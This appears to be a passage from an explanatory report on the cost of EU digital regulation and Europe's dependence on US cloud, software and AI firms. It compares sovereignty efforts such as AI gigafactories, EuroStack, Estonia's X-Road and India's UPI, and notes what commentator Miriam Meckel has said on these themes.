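Nobody has a reliable total for the cost of EU digital law. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, notes that the burden has no uniform measure, partly because some of the laws don't fully apply yet. It cites the Brussels think tank CEPS, which counted 125 current and planned digital laws. The number of laws is a poor measure of cost, however, because one demanding law can cost a company more than twenty that don't affect it.

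Forecasts of the compliance cost for a single product vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A study for the Commission the same year estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. For the Leipzig firm, that would be 5% to 8% of annual sales, and more than the largest fine it could face for breaking the high-risk rules. The final law lets companies scale the quality management system to their size, so a firm with 30 employees should pay less, but how much less will depend on standards that are still unfinished.

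Researchers cannot get better evidence until the high-risk rules apply. They could then compare makers of hiring software in the EU with similar firms in Britain, which has no equivalent law, to see whether the EU firms launch fewer products or raise less money. The comparison would still be imperfect, because British firms that sell to customers in the EU have to follow the Act too.

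## Europe's dependence on US technology firms

The Leipzig firm in the hiring example depends on its American supplier for the model itself as well as for information about bias. If the supplier doubles its prices, or the US government orders it to stop serving European customers, the firm must find another model or stop selling its program. Many European governments depend on US companies in the same way for their e-mail, office software and data storage.

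In publicly available sources, Meckel has said little about Europe's dependence on US technology firms and has only touched on related subjects. Research for this report found no statement by her on Europe's use of American cloud services, software or AI models, and no proposal for reducing it, although her Handelsblatt columns may well contain both.

### States, companies and Trump

The podcast episode "US imperialism, Maduro memes and the fight over truth" came out on 9 January 2026, six days after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the podcast's episode list, Meckel and Matthes discussed whether the intervention meant the end of the rules-based world order, and how to handle the flood of AI content. There is nothing in the description about Europe's technology suppliers or either host's views. A government that ignores international rules may also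 be more willing to use its companies as leverage, but there is no evidence that Meckel drew this conclusion.

Meckel's clearest remark on the ties between technology firms and the Trump administration is her criticism of the e-mail to US federal employees. That criticism concerns Musk's power over Americans. The warning in her book with Steinacker is broader and applies to people in any country who hand their freedom to "the machines and their operators". But the remedies they propose, education and a decisive human say, don't settle whether a government should move its tax office off Microsoft's cloud.

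Others have described the danger to Europe more directly. SWP (2025), an analysis from a Berlin foreign policy institute, describes a new pact between Trump and the technology companies. The industry matters to him at home because it could resist his policies, and abroad because American power over other states partly rests on it. Earlier presidents also knew the industry was important to American power. Biden's administration used antitrust law against the companies' economic power but took care not to weaken their global position. *The path to digital autonomy*, from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, argues that the companies' closeness to Washington makes Europe's existing dependence riskier.

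The word "pact" may suggest more stability than there is. Musk left the government in May 2025 and was quarrelling with Trump in public within days. But the risk to European customers doesn't depend on such friendships, because American companies must obey American law whatever their owners think of the president.

### How dependent Europe is

The common estimate that Europe imports 80% of its digital infrastructure and technology comes from a 2023 European Commission report, which said that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The figure includes Taiwanese chips and Korean phones, so it doesn't measure dependence on the United States. It also combines products and services with very different risks. An office can keep using an imported laptop for years after the maker stops selling it, but it loses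 an online service as soon as the provider switches it off.

The market research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European market for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and computing power in a provider's data centres. European providers had 15%, down from 29% in 2017.

One danger is that American authorities could obtain European data. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets them demand data from an American provider even if the server is in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate committee that he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

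A more dramatic risk is that a US provider cuts off service. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

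*Resilienz durch Unabhängigkeit* (2025), a comment in the economics journal Wirtschaftsdienst, compares Europe's dependence on American digital technology with Germany's reliance on Russian energy before 2022 and concludes that losing the technology would be much harder to cope with. That is probably right, since Germany could buy gas elsewhere but nobody else could quickly take over most of Europe's cloud services. However, the comparison leaves out the harm to US companies, which would lose some of their best customers in a general cut-off. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge any order for such a cut-off in court. Pressure on a single official or institution would harm US companies far less and is therefore more likely.

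### From the Berlin summit to the gigafactories

German chancellor Friedrich Merz and French president Emmanuel Macron held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where companies promised more than €12 billion in investment. A photograph in *KI*, Neuhann's article for the broadcaster ZDF, shows the two leaders meeting investors alongside the European head of General Catalyst. That firm is an American venture capital company, so the push for independence relied partly on American money.

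Governments have since taken different approaches. DW's *Can Europe finally ditch US Tech?* (2026) reports that France decided to stop using Microsoft Windows on millions of government computers. The German armed forces have shortlisted German and French companies for software like that of the American firm Palantir, and planned to test their products in summer 2026. Tech Journal (2026) presents this as an exception to the usual practice of praising digital sovereignty and then acting differently.

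The German government has also courted American companies. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), the digital rights campaigner Markus Beckedahl says the government reasons that if US companies build enough data centres in Germany, the two countries will be so entangled that nothing can happen to Germany. He compares this to buying another carton of cigarettes to quit smoking. His examples are the government's welcome for Nvidia and Amazon at an investor summit and plans for the German intelligence services to use Google's cloud software.

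The government's reasoning has some merit, because a company with billions of euros invested in German buildings has a reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off. But the buildings don't solve the problem of access to data, because the CLOUD Act applies to the company wherever its servers are.

The largest EU-level project is the construction of AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission announced €20 billion for four of them in February 2025, raised the number to as many as five in April, and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. The formal call for bids reportedly opened in July 2026. The gigafactories would give European companies computing power under European control, though most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia. Their scale is also modest, since Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 such chips at one site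 in Memphis in 2025.

It is less clear what the gigafactories are for. Data centres of this size are most useful for training very large models, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reports that the Commission now favours using AI in industry over developing top models of its own. Factories and hospitals that use AI also need chips, so the money would not necessarily be wasted, but they would be running other people's models. Ströbele Romero adds that US companies could still take part under the EU's plans for sovereign clouds. In November 2026 Germany's digital minister was still calling on Europe to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026).

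### India and Estonia

Another 2026 episode of "Meckel & Matthes" was about what Germany could learn from India and Estonia. Both countries are popular examples in the debate on digital sovereignty because their governments built basic digital systems themselves. There is no record of which lessons Meckel drew or whether she considers either country a model. Her closest recorded view is that AI could make democracy more accessible and direct.

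Estonia's system is called X-Road. It has no central database, and each authority keeps its own records. When a clinic needs to know whether a patient has health insurance, its computer sends an encrypted and digitally signed request to the insurance fund, whose computer checks that the clinic is authorised and returns the answer. Both sides log the exchange, and the patient can look up online who has viewed her data. Estonians identify themselves with a state-issued digital identity, and an authority may not ask them for information that the state already holds.

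The digital state has made life easier for Estonians. The podcast *What Can We Learn From Estonia?* (2025) cites a 2017 New Yorker article, according to which they could handle all bureaucracy online except transfers of physical property, such as buying a house. The Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung (2023), a foundation close to Germany's liberal party, argues that the digital state also makes society more resilient in a crisis. Estonia faced such a crisis in 2017, when researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 identity cards. The government blocked the affected certificates and let people update their cards online. The chips came from Infineon, a German company, so using a European supplier did not prevent the problem.

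India built "digital public infrastructure" for a much larger population. *Technology Nationalism in India w/ Divij Joshi* (2025), a podcast on two decades of this work, places the country's "India Stack" within a wider movement for technological sovereignty. The stack includes Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the state links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and the payment system UPI. To pay a vegetable seller through UPI, a customer scans the seller's code with a phone and enters a PIN. A shared switch then sends an instruction to the customer's bank, which pays the seller's bank within seconds. An organisation set up by India's central bank and commercial banks runs the switch, and any approved app can connect to it.

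UPI shows both the value and the limits of this approach. In 2025 Google Pay and PhonePe, which belongs mostly to the American retailer Walmart, handled more than 80% of its payments. American companies still operate in India's payment system, but India sets the rules they follow, and a customer who dislikes Google Pay can switch to another app and still pay the same seller. Europeans who pay by card usually depend on Visa or Mastercard for the network itself. Aadhaar is a more doubtful model. Some poor Indians have lost food rations because the scanner didn't recognise their worn fingerprints, and a European state that copied it would need another reliable way to identify people when the scanner fails.

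Neither country offers much help with AI models or chips. Their example is more relevant to Germany's delay in putting public services online, which it can't blame on American companies. A 2017 law required German authorities to put 575 kinds of public service online by the end of 2022, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026), in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech*, argue that Europe's dependence is also largely its own doing. They object to portraying Europe as a victim of digital colonialism because this hides Europe's own responsibility and plays down the injustice of real colonialism.

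### What independence would cost

The most ambitious plan is the EuroStack, a European version of every layer of digital technology, from chips and data centres to software and AI. *Digitale Souveränität erreichen* (2025), a comment by its designers, presents it as an answer to Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers of cloud services, semiconductors, AI and data. A report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimated the cost at about €300 billion over ten years.

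The EU could afford that, since it comes to less than 0.2% of its annual economic output, but it may not be enough. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together invested around $400 billion in 2025, and they already have the customers. A European cloud that costs more and does less will lose its customers as soon as the subsidies end.

Supporters of a smaller programme reply that Europe needs only enough of its own technology that nobody can blackmail it, starting where a cut-off would do most harm. This is the stronger position. A town hall can already move its e-mail and documents to European software, but no European company can replace Nvidia's best chips. Europe also has leverage, because the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

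Earlier programmes have a poor record. France and Germany announced a European search engine, Quaero, in 2005, and Germany pulled out before there was a product. France put public money into two national cloud companies in 2012, and both failed. The Franco-German cloud project Gaia-X, which began in 2019, produced mostly standards and admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. The usual counterexamples are Airbus and the satellite navigation system Galileo, which ran years late and billions over budget but works. Unlike the cloud projects, both had a clear product, and Galileo had a government willing to pay until it was finished.

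Public procurement could supply the missing customers. The CIA did this for Amazon in 2013 with a cloud contract worth about $600 million, when many large organisations still distrusted the cloud. Bundesbank (2026) lists possible measures for digital sovereignty, including the strategic use of public demand, secure financing and turning research into products. It rates measures from 1 to 5 for feasibility and effect, which is a sensible way to avoid paying for everything at once.

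Preferring European suppliers also has drawbacks. *Europas Streben nach Technologiesouveränität*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, finds many sovereignty measures inconsistent with the EU's own policies on trade, investment and the single market. In *Digitale Souveränität*, Blankertz (2026) thinks the EU's plans copy Trump's belief in the right of the stronger and even deepen dependence. She wants people to shape technology collectively for the common good. Her alternative is harder to turn into a purchasing decision, but she has a point about power, because a European company that dominates the market can also raise prices and lock in its customers. Meckel and Steinacker's warning about the operators of machines would apply to that company as much as to Microsoft.

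Replacing software also takes people who can use the replacement. Munich moved about 15,000 city computers to the free operating system Linux, but in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows, partly because staff complained. The state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting a similar switch at about 30,000 workplaces. It finished moving its e-mail off Microsoft's software in October 2025, after months of complaints from judges and police officers about failures. Training, the remedy Meckel recommends most often for AI, would help here too, but only after a government has decided to switch and found a replacement.
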